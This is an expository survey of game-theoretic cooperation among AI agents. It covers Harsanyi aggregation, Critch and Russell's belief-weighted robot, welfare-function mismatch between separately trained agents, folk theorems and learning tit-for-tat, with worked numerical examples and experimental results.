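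Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, settle when linear rules are optimal in the original problem. Let σ be the standard deviation of x and k²u² the cost of moving x by u. If σ is at most ½, linear rules are optimal for every positive k. For larger σ, k must reach a threshold that rises towards 2 as σ grows. In the standard version, σ is 5 and k is 0.2, well below the threshold of about 1.98. Below the threshold, no optimal rule for player 1 belongs to a broad class of well-behaved functions, including all those made from finitely many polynomial pieces. Simple rules may still come very close to the lowest cost.

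Teams can be hard to optimise even when actions don't affect signals. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans that the general problem is NP-hard in this case.

### Bayesian potentials

Ui extends Radner's results to players with separate payoffs. A Bayesian potential is a function of the actions and the state of the world that is an exact potential in every state. A player's gain from switching actions therefore equals the change in the potential in every state, so the two are also equal on average over the states that remain possible after the player sees a signal. The game thus has the same equilibria as a team whose members all receive the potential as their payoff. If the potential meets Radner's conditions, every equilibrium is optimal for that team.

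Take the two firms from earlier with free production, but let the price be 12 + t − Q, where t is a demand shock with mean 0 and variance 1. Each firm sees t plus an independent error with variance 1. The Bayesian potential is

(12 + t)(q₁ + q₂) − q₁² − q₂² − q₁q₂,

which is concave and quadratic. In the only equilibrium, each firm produces 4 plus one fifth of its signal. If both knew t, they would produce 4 plus one third of it.

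More information never hurts a team that uses it optimally, because the members could agree to ignore it, but it can hurt players with separate payoffs. Suppose each of two players chooses a number a, which adds 2θa − a² to their own payoff and reduces the other player's payoff by 2a², where θ is random with mean 0 and variance 1. If neither knows θ, both choose 0 and receive a payoff of 0. If both know θ, each chooses a = θ, which on average adds 1 to their own payoff and reduces the other's by 2. The expected potential, which leaves out the harm they do to each other, rises from 0 to 2, while the expected total payoff falls from 0 to −2.

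### When one agent loses sight of another

In these examples, the players have private information about the world. Brown and colleagues instead studied an agent that loses information about another agent's action. In their main model, welfare W lies between 0 and 1 and is an exact potential, as it is when a designer gives each agent its marginal contribution to welfare as its payoff. Player 1 can no longer see what player 2 does, so it replaces each payoff that depends on player 2 with a proxy, such as the average, highest or lowest payoff that player 2's possible actions would produce. No switch by player 2 changes player 1's payoff by more than a small amount ε.

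For any positive ε, however small, Brown and colleagues construct a game in which every reasonable proxy leads to a large loss of welfare. When player 1 can no longer observe player 2, the *best* outcome at which best-response play can settle has at most ε times the welfare of the *worst* such outcome when player 1 could. Using log-linear response instead of best responses doesn't prevent this.

Even a small uncertainty can greatly reduce welfare. With the average, highest or lowest payoff as the proxy, one mistaken move by player 1 lowers welfare by at most 2ε, and the other players' moves only raise it. But their replies can put player 1 in a position to make another mistake, and then another, so welfare falls in many small steps. If ε is small, a large loss requires a large game. Brown and colleagues prove that under log-linear response with few mistakes, a game with fewer than k combinations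 of actions keeps at least 1 − 8ε(k − 1) of its welfare. With ε = 0.001 and 25 combinations, the guarantee is 80%.

Giving all agents the same payoff helps only partly. If player 1 always assumes that player 2 will do whatever is best, the optimum remains an equilibrium and no new pure equilibria appear, but log-linear response can still end up at outcomes with almost no welfare. Surprisingly, hiding player 2 from *all* the other agents fixes this if they all make the same optimistic assumption, and welfare is then at least 1 − ε of the maximum. These are worst-case results, so they don't describe what usually happens when a connection fails.

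### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Marschak and Radner's teams start with a common objective. In 1955, John Harsanyi asked what form such an objective can take if the members have different utilities. He assumed that each member and the group rank gambles by expected utility, and that they all use the same probabilities. If the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is, its utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. If the group also prefers one gamble to another whenever some members do and none has the opposite preference, all the weights are positive.

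The theorem rules out the product and the minimum as the group's utility. In the concert example, the product is higher for a coin toss between Bach and Stravinsky than for either concert, but a group that maximises expected utility can't prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss may be better, because it gives everyone a fair chance. Anyone who agrees with him has to reject Harsanyi's assumption that the group should maximise expected utility. The theorem also doesn't supply the weights, so the group still has to compare one person's payoffs with another's.

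### People with different beliefs

The assumption of shared probabilities is essential. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1979 that a group that combines its members' probabilities and utilities separately can't in general respect every unanimous preference unless it adopts one member's beliefs. Philippe Mongin reached a similar conclusion in 1995 within Leonard Savage's theory, in which both beliefs and values are inferred from a person's choices. When the members differ enough in both, the group can respect unanimity only by adopting one member's preferences, if at all.

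Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give an example in which Alice and Bob will receive a cake and a robot will divide it for them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. They could tell the robot to split the cake, or to give all of it to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green.

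| | Alice expects | Bob expects | Actual total, whatever the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the cake | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Bet on the colour | 27 | 27 | 30 |

Both prefer the bet. But suppose the robot looks at the cake and then maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with a fixed weight w for Alice and 1 − w for Bob. Whatever the cake's colour, giving Alice everything scores 30w, splitting scores 20, and giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − w). The robot therefore splits the cake if w is between 1/3 and 2/3, always gives Bob everything if w is lower, and always gives Alice everything if w is higher. Two options tie when w is exactly 1/3 or 2/3, but Critch and Russell prove that no way of breaking ties can give both people the 27 they expect from the bet.

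### Weights that follow the predictions

In Critch's solution, the robot multiplies each person's initial weight by the probability that person had assigned to what the robot has since observed. It then chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of expected utilities, each calculated from that person's own beliefs. Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal policy must follow this rule for some initial weights.

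With equal initial weights, a red cake leaves Alice with 90% of the total weight. Giving her everything then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting scores 20, so the robot carries out the bet. Smaller disagreements have less effect. If Alice were only 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, giving Alice all of a red cake would score 18, so the robot would split it.

However, evidence can build up. Suppose the robot watches two draws from an urn before dividing the cake. Alice thinks each ball has a 60% chance of being red, Bob thinks the chance is 40%, and both regard the draws as independent.

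| Balls drawn | Alice's share of the weight | Who gets the cake |
|---|---|---|
| Two red | 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 69% | Alice |
| One of each | 50% | Both, half each |
| Two green | 31% | Bob |

Alice and Bob each expect 0.36 × 30 + 0.48 × 20 = 20.4 from this policy, so both think it is slightly better than always splitting.

The proof treats the two people's views as two possible worlds. The robot acts as if a coin toss had decided which world it is in, with the initial weights as the probabilities. Bayes' rule then shifts the weight towards the world that better predicts the observations. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, both weights change by the same factor, so their ratio stays fixed and the robot maximises Harsanyi's weighted sum.

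Critch and Russell assume that both people know the robot's policy and each other's beliefs, and still disagree. In practice, Bob might learn something from Alice's confidence. People would also need a reason to report their beliefs honestly, as they do with their payoffs. If the cake turns out to be red, Bob will regret the agreement, so someone has to enforce it.

A deeper objection is that Alice and Bob agree on the bet only because they disagree about the facts, which Mongin called spurious unanimity. The last column of the cake table shows that the bet produces a total of 30 and splitting produces 40, and anyone with a single set of beliefs would expect these totals. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that a group should respect unanimous preferences only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. They showed that the group can then use a weighted average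 of the members' beliefs and a weighted sum of their utilities. Such a group would split the cake if it gave Alice and Bob similar weights. Critch's rule describes the contract the two would sign, but a planner who cares about their actual welfare has a good reason not to offer it.

Critch published the first version of this result in January 2017 as *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, and a further paper with Nishant Desai and Stuart Russell at the NeurIPS conference in 2018. A related problem arises when people discount the future at different rates. If Alice multiplies payoffs by 0.9 for each year of delay and Bob by 0.5, then a plan that maximises the sum of their discounted payoffs gives Alice almost six times Bob's weight after three years. A reward function that combines such preferences consistently can't depend only on the current situation, as the title of *Consistent Aggregation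 of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) states.

### Which welfare function should they share?

People who agree about all the facts can still disagree about what to maximise. Stastny and colleagues call a game a bargaining problem if it has several Pareto-optimal equilibria and the players prefer different ones. Some of these equilibria are hard to defend. If one gives the players 15 and 10 and another gives them 1 and 11, no impartial welfare function favours the second. An impartial function ranks 1 and 11 the same as 11 and 1, which is worse for both players than 15 and 10.

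A coin toss that both players can see is an obvious compromise in a symmetric bargaining problem, but in an asymmetric one, such as the concert example, reasonable welfare functions can lead to different outcomes. Besides the sum, the product and the minimum, Stastny and colleagues discuss the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most they could gain. All four are impartial, but each lacks some attractive property. Rescaling one player's payoffs can change the outcome under the sum or the minimum. The product can leave a player worse off when there is more to share, and removing an option that nobody would have chosen can change the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

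This matters for AI systems that different developers train separately. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues tested it with a repeated version of the concert game in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a working draft from March 2021. One of their training methods, a form of tit-for-tat, teaches an agent to maximise a chosen welfare function and to punish partners who defect. Some agents learned to maximise the total payoff, and others learned to maximise a welfare function that penalises inequality. The table shows average payoffs per round over 40 training runs.

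| Pair of agents | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both total payoff, trained together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both total payoff, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both inequality-averse, trained separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Agents with different welfare functions went to different concerts in every round, although each was following a defensible idea of a good outcome. The experimenters also tried LOLA, a method in which each agent takes into account how its learning affects the other's. LOLA doesn't use an explicit welfare function, but different runs settled on different patterns, such as always choosing Bach or alternating between the two concerts. Agents that had trained together averaged payoffs of 2.69 and 1.34, while agents from different runs averaged 1.30 and 0.70. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where every common welfare function recommends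 mutual cooperation, separately trained LOLA agents did not have this problem.

The November 2021 paper by Stastny and colleagues added a game in which two agents move around a grid and collect coins. They can collect some coins alone but have to collect others together, which benefits one agent more than the other. A score of 1 means the best possible result under at least one of the two welfare functions, and 0 means cooperation failed. When both tit-for-tat agents maximised their total payoff, they scored 0.82. When the second agent was inequality-averse instead, the score dropped to 0.12, partly because an agent could mistake the other's idea of fairness for defection and punish it. With the roles reversed, the pair scored 0.92, so a mismatch isn't always harmful.

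### Flexible agents and exploitation

The proposed remedy is to give each agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. If its partner seems to be following a different function, the agent picks again from its set, and it punishes only behaviour that fits no function in the set. In the concert game, such agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no function in common. In the coin game, making the second agent flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69.

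Flexibility has a drawback, which is easiest to see in a simpler scheme from the March draft. Before playing, both agents announce which welfare functions they accept. They then pick one at random from those on both lists. If the lists have none in common, each agent uses its own favourite.

| Payoffs | Player 2 accepts only equality | Player 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 accepts only the total | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
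| Player 1 accepts both | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both players are flexible, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 1.5. But if the other stays flexible, player 1 can get 4 by insisting on the total, and player 2 can get 2 by insisting on equality. If both insist, they get nothing. Choosing what to announce is therefore a bargaining problem too. By contrast, when two players have identical interests and only need to match, accepting both options is never worse than insisting on one.

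No design removes this conflict completely. Suppose player 1 uses a policy from an equilibrium that maximises the total payoff, and player 2 uses one from an equilibrium that equalises payoffs. Player 1 can't get more than 2 per round, because otherwise player 1 would have had a reason to abandon the equal-payoff equilibrium. Player 2 can't get more than 1, because otherwise player 2 would have had a reason to abandon the total-maximising equilibrium. Any pair of policies that does better must include at least one that isn't part of such an equilibrium, and a partner can exploit that policy.

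The developers could avoid the problem by agreeing on a welfare function before training, though the March draft says full coordination is likely to become intractable as systems grow more complex. The experiments also assume that each agent knows the other's rewards and has the same model of the environment. If agents disagree about what to believe, including which probabilities to start from (the prior selection problem), a longer list of welfare functions won't help them.

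## Repeated games in which punishment supports the welfare maximum

Tit-for-tat agents can cooperate without fines, changes to their payoffs or enforced contracts, because a player who defects in one round loses the partner's cooperation in the next. Such threats work only if the players expect to meet again, and even then they can support only some outcomes.

### The folk theorem

Suppose the same players face the same game round after round, with no fixed last round, and see what everyone did before. A payoff in the next round is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now. This discount factor, between 0 and 1, reflects the players' patience or the probability of another round. A player's average payoff is

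(1 − δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …),

where u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on are the payoffs in successive rounds. A player who gets 6 in every round averages 6.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, define player i's reservation value as the payoff player i gets by responding as well as possible when the others choose the strategies that hurt player i most. Player i can respond this well in every round, so their average payoff in any equilibrium is at least this value. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma the reservation value is 1, because a player who always defects never gets less.

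By the folk theorem, if players are patient enough, a Nash equilibrium can sustain any average payoffs that some pattern of play can produce and that give every player more than their minimum. (The name comes from the 1950s, when game theorists knew the result but nobody had published it.) In the simplest proof, the players follow the agreed pattern until someone deviates, then hold that person to the minimum forever. Patient players don't deviate, because they would lose more from the punishment than they would gain from deviating once.

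The punishers may not want to carry out this threat, since it can hurt them too. James Friedman avoided the problem by using an equilibrium of the single-round game as the punishment, so no player gains by deviating from it. This punishment can support any outcome that all players prefer to that equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that harsher threats can also be credible. With two players, each holds down the other's payoff for a limited number of rounds after a deviation. With more players, their result requires the possible payoffs to vary enough that those who punish can be rewarded.

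Team games lack this variety. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and all get 1 if the three coins match and 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to 0 by showing different sides. But whatever probabilities the players use, at least two of them each show the same side with probability ½ or more, so the third can get at least ¼ by showing that side too. Since all three share the payoff, no credible equilibrium averages less than ¼, however patient the players are.

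### Permanent retaliation in the running game

Suppose both partners on the joint project cooperate until someone defects, and then defect forever. A player who defects gets 9 once and 1 in every later round, for an average of

9(1 − δ) + δ = 9 − 8δ.

Defecting and then facing mutual defection gives a player no more than the 6 from cooperating if δ is at least 3/8. The threat is credible because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the single-round game. No harsher threat exists, because the payoff of 1 from mutual defection is also the lowest a player can be held to, so no strategy can sustain constant mutual cooperation when δ is below 3/8.

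*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition for permanent retaliation to deter deviation: δ ≥ (best possible payoff − agreed payoff) / (best possible payoff − punishment payoff). Players must be more patient if the punishment is shorter. If they return to cooperation after one round of mutual defection, the deviator gains 3 now and loses 5 in the next round, so δ must be at least 3/5.

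This cooperation breaks down if the players know which round is last. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect there whatever happened before. The threat of punishment then can't deter defection in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin show that in a long but finite game, a small chance that a player is "irrational" in a suitable way can restore cooperation. By varying the kind of irrationality, they can approximate any outcome that the folk theorem allows.

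### Strategic equivalence does not survive repetition

In the strategically equivalent team game, both players receive the potential, which is 0 for mutual cooperation, 3 for a single defection and 4 for mutual defection. When this game is repeated, either player can secure at least 3 in every round by defecting, so no discount factor can sustain mutual cooperation. Retaliation, which deterred defection in the original game, would now raise the deviator's payoff from 3 to 4.

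The two games differ only in the opponent-only term, which is 6 if the other player cooperates and −3 if the other defects. Multiplying this term by a number κ before adding it to the potential gives a family of strategically equivalent games:

| κ | Both cooperate | Lone defector | Both defect | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 15 | −2 | 0.18 |
| 1 (running game) | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0.375 |
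| 1/2 | 3 | 6 | 2.5 | 0.86 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | None |
| 0 (potential only) | 0 | 3 | 4 | None |

In a single round, these games give players the same incentive to defect. When they are repeated, however, a player's choice in one round can affect what the other does in later rounds, and the opponent-only term determines how much retaliation hurts. Dropping that term before studying the repeated game therefore removes the punishment.

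### Principals who choose learning algorithms

Folk-theorem strategies require players to know the game, but developers may deploy AI agents that learn the game as they play. In the working paper *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché (2020) treat the choice of agent as a game in itself, which they call a learning game. Its players are the principals, the people or organisations the agents act for. Each principal chooses a learning algorithm, a rule that turns everything an agent has observed into its current policy. The payoffs are the agents' long-run average rewards.

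A learning equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so no principal can gain by deploying a different algorithm. Agents that learn to play an equilibrium of the underlying game don't necessarily form a learning equilibrium, because a principal might still do better with an agent that learns differently. A learning equilibrium is *welfare-optimal* if it also maximises a chosen welfare function.

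Clifton and Riché designed learning tit-for-tat to approximate such an equilibrium. Each agent uses a standard neural-network method to train two policies, a cooperative one on the sum of both agents' rewards and a punishing one on the negative of its partner's reward. It normally follows the cooperative policy, but when it detects a defection, it switches to the punishing policy for one episode of 20 steps.

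Defection is hard to detect because the agent sees its partner's actions but not the policy behind them, and even a cooperative learner makes mistakes and tries things out. The agent therefore fits two models to the partner's recent actions. The first represents a partner that is learning to maximise the total reward, with some random exploration, the amount of which the agent estimates. The second is flexible enough to fit almost any behaviour. The agent compares the two models on many random resamples of the data and infers defection if the cooperative model fits worse in at least a share q of them. Raising q makes the test more cautious but less sensitive.

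An agent also announces when it is punishing. Its partner then does not retaliate or count the punishment as evidence of defection, which prevents the two from punishing each other endlessly.

### Results in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game

Clifton and Riché used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that pays −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, 0 to a lone defector and −3 to the cooperator. They also used the Coin Game, in which two agents move around a grid and get 1 for picking up any coin, but an agent loses 2 when its partner takes a coin of the agent's colour. In both environments, pairs of learning tit-for-tat agents with q = 0.95 learned to cooperate.

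The agents also faced an "exploiter" that simulates the test and defects only when it expects to go unpunished. The exploiter eventually cooperated as well. Against a purely selfish learner, the learning tit-for-tat agent kept punishing, which greatly reduced its own payoff.

The exploiter in those runs knew the value of q. In another experiment, the principals chose their agents without knowing each other's choice. The table gives some of the average payoffs over 4,000 steps of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

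| Player 1's agent | Against a sensitive agent (q = 0.55) | Against a cautious agent (q = 0.95) | Against an exploiter that assumes q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (q = 0.55) | −1.28, −1.20 | −0.98, −1.38 | −0.91, −1.81 |
| Cautious (q = 0.95) | −1.21, −1.06 | −1.11, −1.11 | −1.41, −0.98 |

Two sensitive agents do worse together than two cautious ones, presumably because they punish each other by mistake. But a cautious agent earns 0.3 less per step against the exploiter than against another cautious agent, while the exploiter does badly against a sensitive one. In the only equilibrium of the full experiment, player 1 mostly picks the cautious agent and sometimes the sensitive one, and player 2 picks the exploiter 12% of the time. These percentages are uncertain because the exploiter earns only 0.08 more against a cautious agent than a sensitive agent does, and the standard errors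 are up to 0.1. Over longer runs, every combination of agents settled on mutual cooperation.

The evidence is early and comes from two small environments and a handful of opponents. Clifton and Riché don't prove that no other algorithm could exploit their agents. They also assume two agents that know each other's rewards, which leaves out the incentive to misreport them.

### Punishment on statistical evidence

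Capitaine and colleagues have since proved a folk theorem, in a simpler setting, for players who punish based on a test. The players know the game and agree on mixed strategies, but they see only one another's actions. A partner who should defect with probability one tenth may, by chance, defect three times in the first ten rounds. The players therefore keep testing whether the actions fit the agreement, and they switch permanently to an equilibrium of the single-round game once there is strong enough evidence that the actions don't fit.

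Slow detection and false alarms both make cooperation harder to sustain. Suppose the best payoff is 9, the agreed payoff is 6 and the punishment payoff is 1. If detection is immediate and certain, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.375. If detection takes ten rounds on average and the probability of ever raising a false alarm is 5%, a discount factor of at least about 0.92 is sufficient.

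Capitaine and colleagues offer two tests for deviation. The first limits the probability of a false alarm over the whole infinite game but covers only deviators who stick to one fixed mixed strategy. The second checks actions in batches and deters any kind of deviation, but doesn't limit the probability of a false alarm over the whole game. Neither result covers learning tit-for-tat, where the partner's policy is supposed to change as it learns.

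### Welfare equilibria

Levi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Danger Of Arrogance*, use welfare functions without punishment. They start from the Stackelberg strategy, which is the best choice for a player whose opponent will see it and respond selfishly. They show that several methods designed to influence an opponent's learning, including LOLA, approximate this strategy. The strategy can fail badly when both players use it. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If each assumes that the other will respond by swerving, both drive straight and get −100 instead of the 1 they expected.

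In a *welfare equilibrium*, each player still assumes that the opponent will respond selfishly, but chooses the strategy that maximises some welfare function under that assumption. Despite the name, the result need not be a Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, for example, if each player's welfare function is their own reward, they crash. If both instead maximise the smaller of the two rewards, they reach Chicken's mixed equilibrium and do better than by always crashing.

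Players can have a selfish reason to choose an unselfish welfare function. Levi and colleagues report these rewards in another two-player game, the Tandem Game:

| | Player 2 maximises own reward | Player 2 maximises the smaller reward |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 maximises own reward | −30, −30 | −6.24, −11.24 |
| Player 1 maximises the smaller reward | −11.24, −6.24 | 0, 0 |

Maximising the smaller reward is better for player 1 in both columns, and likewise for player 2. But Levi and colleagues know of no welfare function that works well in every game. In a version of the concert game, maximising the smaller reward gives the players no way to settle on a concert. Minimising the difference between their rewards leads to the mixed equilibrium, which is fair but worse for both than going together to either concert.

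The WelFuSe algorithm therefore tries several welfare functions over many episodes and keeps those that bring the agent the most reward. In Chicken, a WelFuSe agent learned to be selfish against an opponent that simply improves its own reward. When two WelFuSe agents met, both rejected the selfish objective and avoided the crash. The method requires many practice episodes against the same kind of opponent, which agents may not get before a serious conflict.

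### Does an agent that punishes optimise welfare?

Clifton described the principals' problem in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020), a few months before the working paper. In a published exchange about that article, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah at first assumed that the principals shared the goal of maximising welfare. Clifton replied that they generally have different goals, and that punishments enforce the welfare-maximising equilibrium.

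Shah called the agreement on a welfare function a heuristic rather than an optimal strategy. Clifton answered that whether a strategy is optimal depends on what the other players do, and that the players use the welfare function to select one of many equilibria. Shah still questioned what it means to optimise a welfare function while punishing an opponent, since punishment does not increase welfare. Shah added that some simple welfare functions might have no equilibrium that optimises them.

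On the first point, one is right about strategies and the other about actions. If both players in the running game threaten permanent retaliation, they cooperate forever and the total is 12 in every round. Their *strategies* maximise welfare, and the punishment never happens. But if someone does defect, carrying out the threat yields a total of 2 per round, while returning to cooperation would yield 12. An agent that always *acted* to maximise the total would therefore forgive, and a selfish partner who knew this could defect in every round. Learning tit-for-tat avoids this by having a second policy with a different objective. It also sometimes punishes by mistake, so it does lose some welfare.

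### Welfare maxima that no threat can support

Shah's second suspicion is correct. In the earlier version of the running game with player 1's payoffs multiplied by 10, the total payoff is highest, at 90, when player 1 defects alone. Player 2 gets 0 there but can guarantee 1 by defecting, so no punishment can make player 2 accept this outcome in every round. If the principals' welfare function is the total payoff, this game has no welfare-optimal equilibrium.

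Patient players can still come close to the welfare maximum. If player 2 always cooperates and player 1 cooperates in one round out of five, player 2 averages about 1.2 and the total averages about 85. The principals could also choose a different welfare function, such as the product of the payoffs. The product is highest at mutual cooperation, which the players can sustain with the same discount factor of 3/8 as before.

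In symmetric games, if the outcome with the highest total gives one player less than they can guarantee themselves, taking turns solves the problem without lowering the total. *Foolproof Cooperative Learning* (Jacq, Perolat and colleagues, 2020) studies a game in which mutual cooperation pays −1 each, mutual defection pays −2 each, and a lone defector gets 10 while the cooperator gets −3. The total is highest when exactly one player defects, but the cooperator's −3 is below the −2 that any player can guarantee by defecting. If the players alternate, each averages 3.5.

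Jacq and colleagues prove that, in any symmetric repeated game, rotating the roles in a plan that maximises the total payoff also maximises the smallest payoff and never leaves a player below their minimum. Their algorithm learns such a plan and punishes a deviator for enough rounds to cancel the gain. They prove that the algorithm is a learning equilibrium for these games, assuming that the agents can tell one another when they are experimenting and that no two of them defect together. In tests on the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, selfish learners eventually did worse against the algorithm than it did against itself.

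### Problems that remain after agreement on a welfare function

Even if the principals agree on a welfare function, they face what Clifton calls the equilibrium selection problem, because different equilibria can maximise the same function. In the game where players take turns defecting, who defects first affects neither the total payoff nor fairness. But if each developer trains an agent to defect in odd rounds and cooperate in even ones, both agents get −2 in odd rounds and −1 in even ones. They average −1.5 instead of 3.5, and less if each treats the other's first defection as a violation and retaliates.

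Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes the same gap in team games. Treating the team as a single decision-maker preserves the best achievable value but loses information about which of several best joint actions each agent will pick.

A prior is the probability an agent assigns to something before it sees the relevant evidence. The prior selection problem is that agents from different developers may start with different priors about each other's private information. In Clifton's example, one agent threatens another, and the target doesn't know whether the threatener has committed itself to carrying out the threat. Suppose the target loses 3 if it gives in and 10 if the threat is carried out. It gives in only if it thinks the probability of a real commitment is above 30%.

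If the target's probability is 20% but the threatener believes it is 40%, the threatener commits, the target refuses, and both get the outcome they like least. This can't happen if both use the same probability, because above 30% the target gives in, and below 30% the threatener has no reason to commit.

The target gains by understating its probability, so asking the agents for their probabilities would not be enough. Clifton suggests that, at least for high-stakes encounters, the principals could agree in advance on a rule for calculating a common probability from evidence both agents have seen.

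Shah saw both problems as cases of a more general problem, in which an agent doesn't know enough about its partner. An agent with well-founded beliefs about its partner could act on them. But it is hard for both agents to have such beliefs at once, since each would need beliefs about what the other believes about it. Clifton agreed with another participant, Michael Dennis, that game theorists usually stop this regress by assuming a common prior, and pointed out that someone then has to choose the prior.

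Shah also objected that principals who can coordinate their agents so closely might as well deploy a single agent. Clifton's article acknowledges that this would remove the need for enforcement but doubts that principals can count on it. They may be able to agree only on how their agents should bargain in the most dangerous situations.
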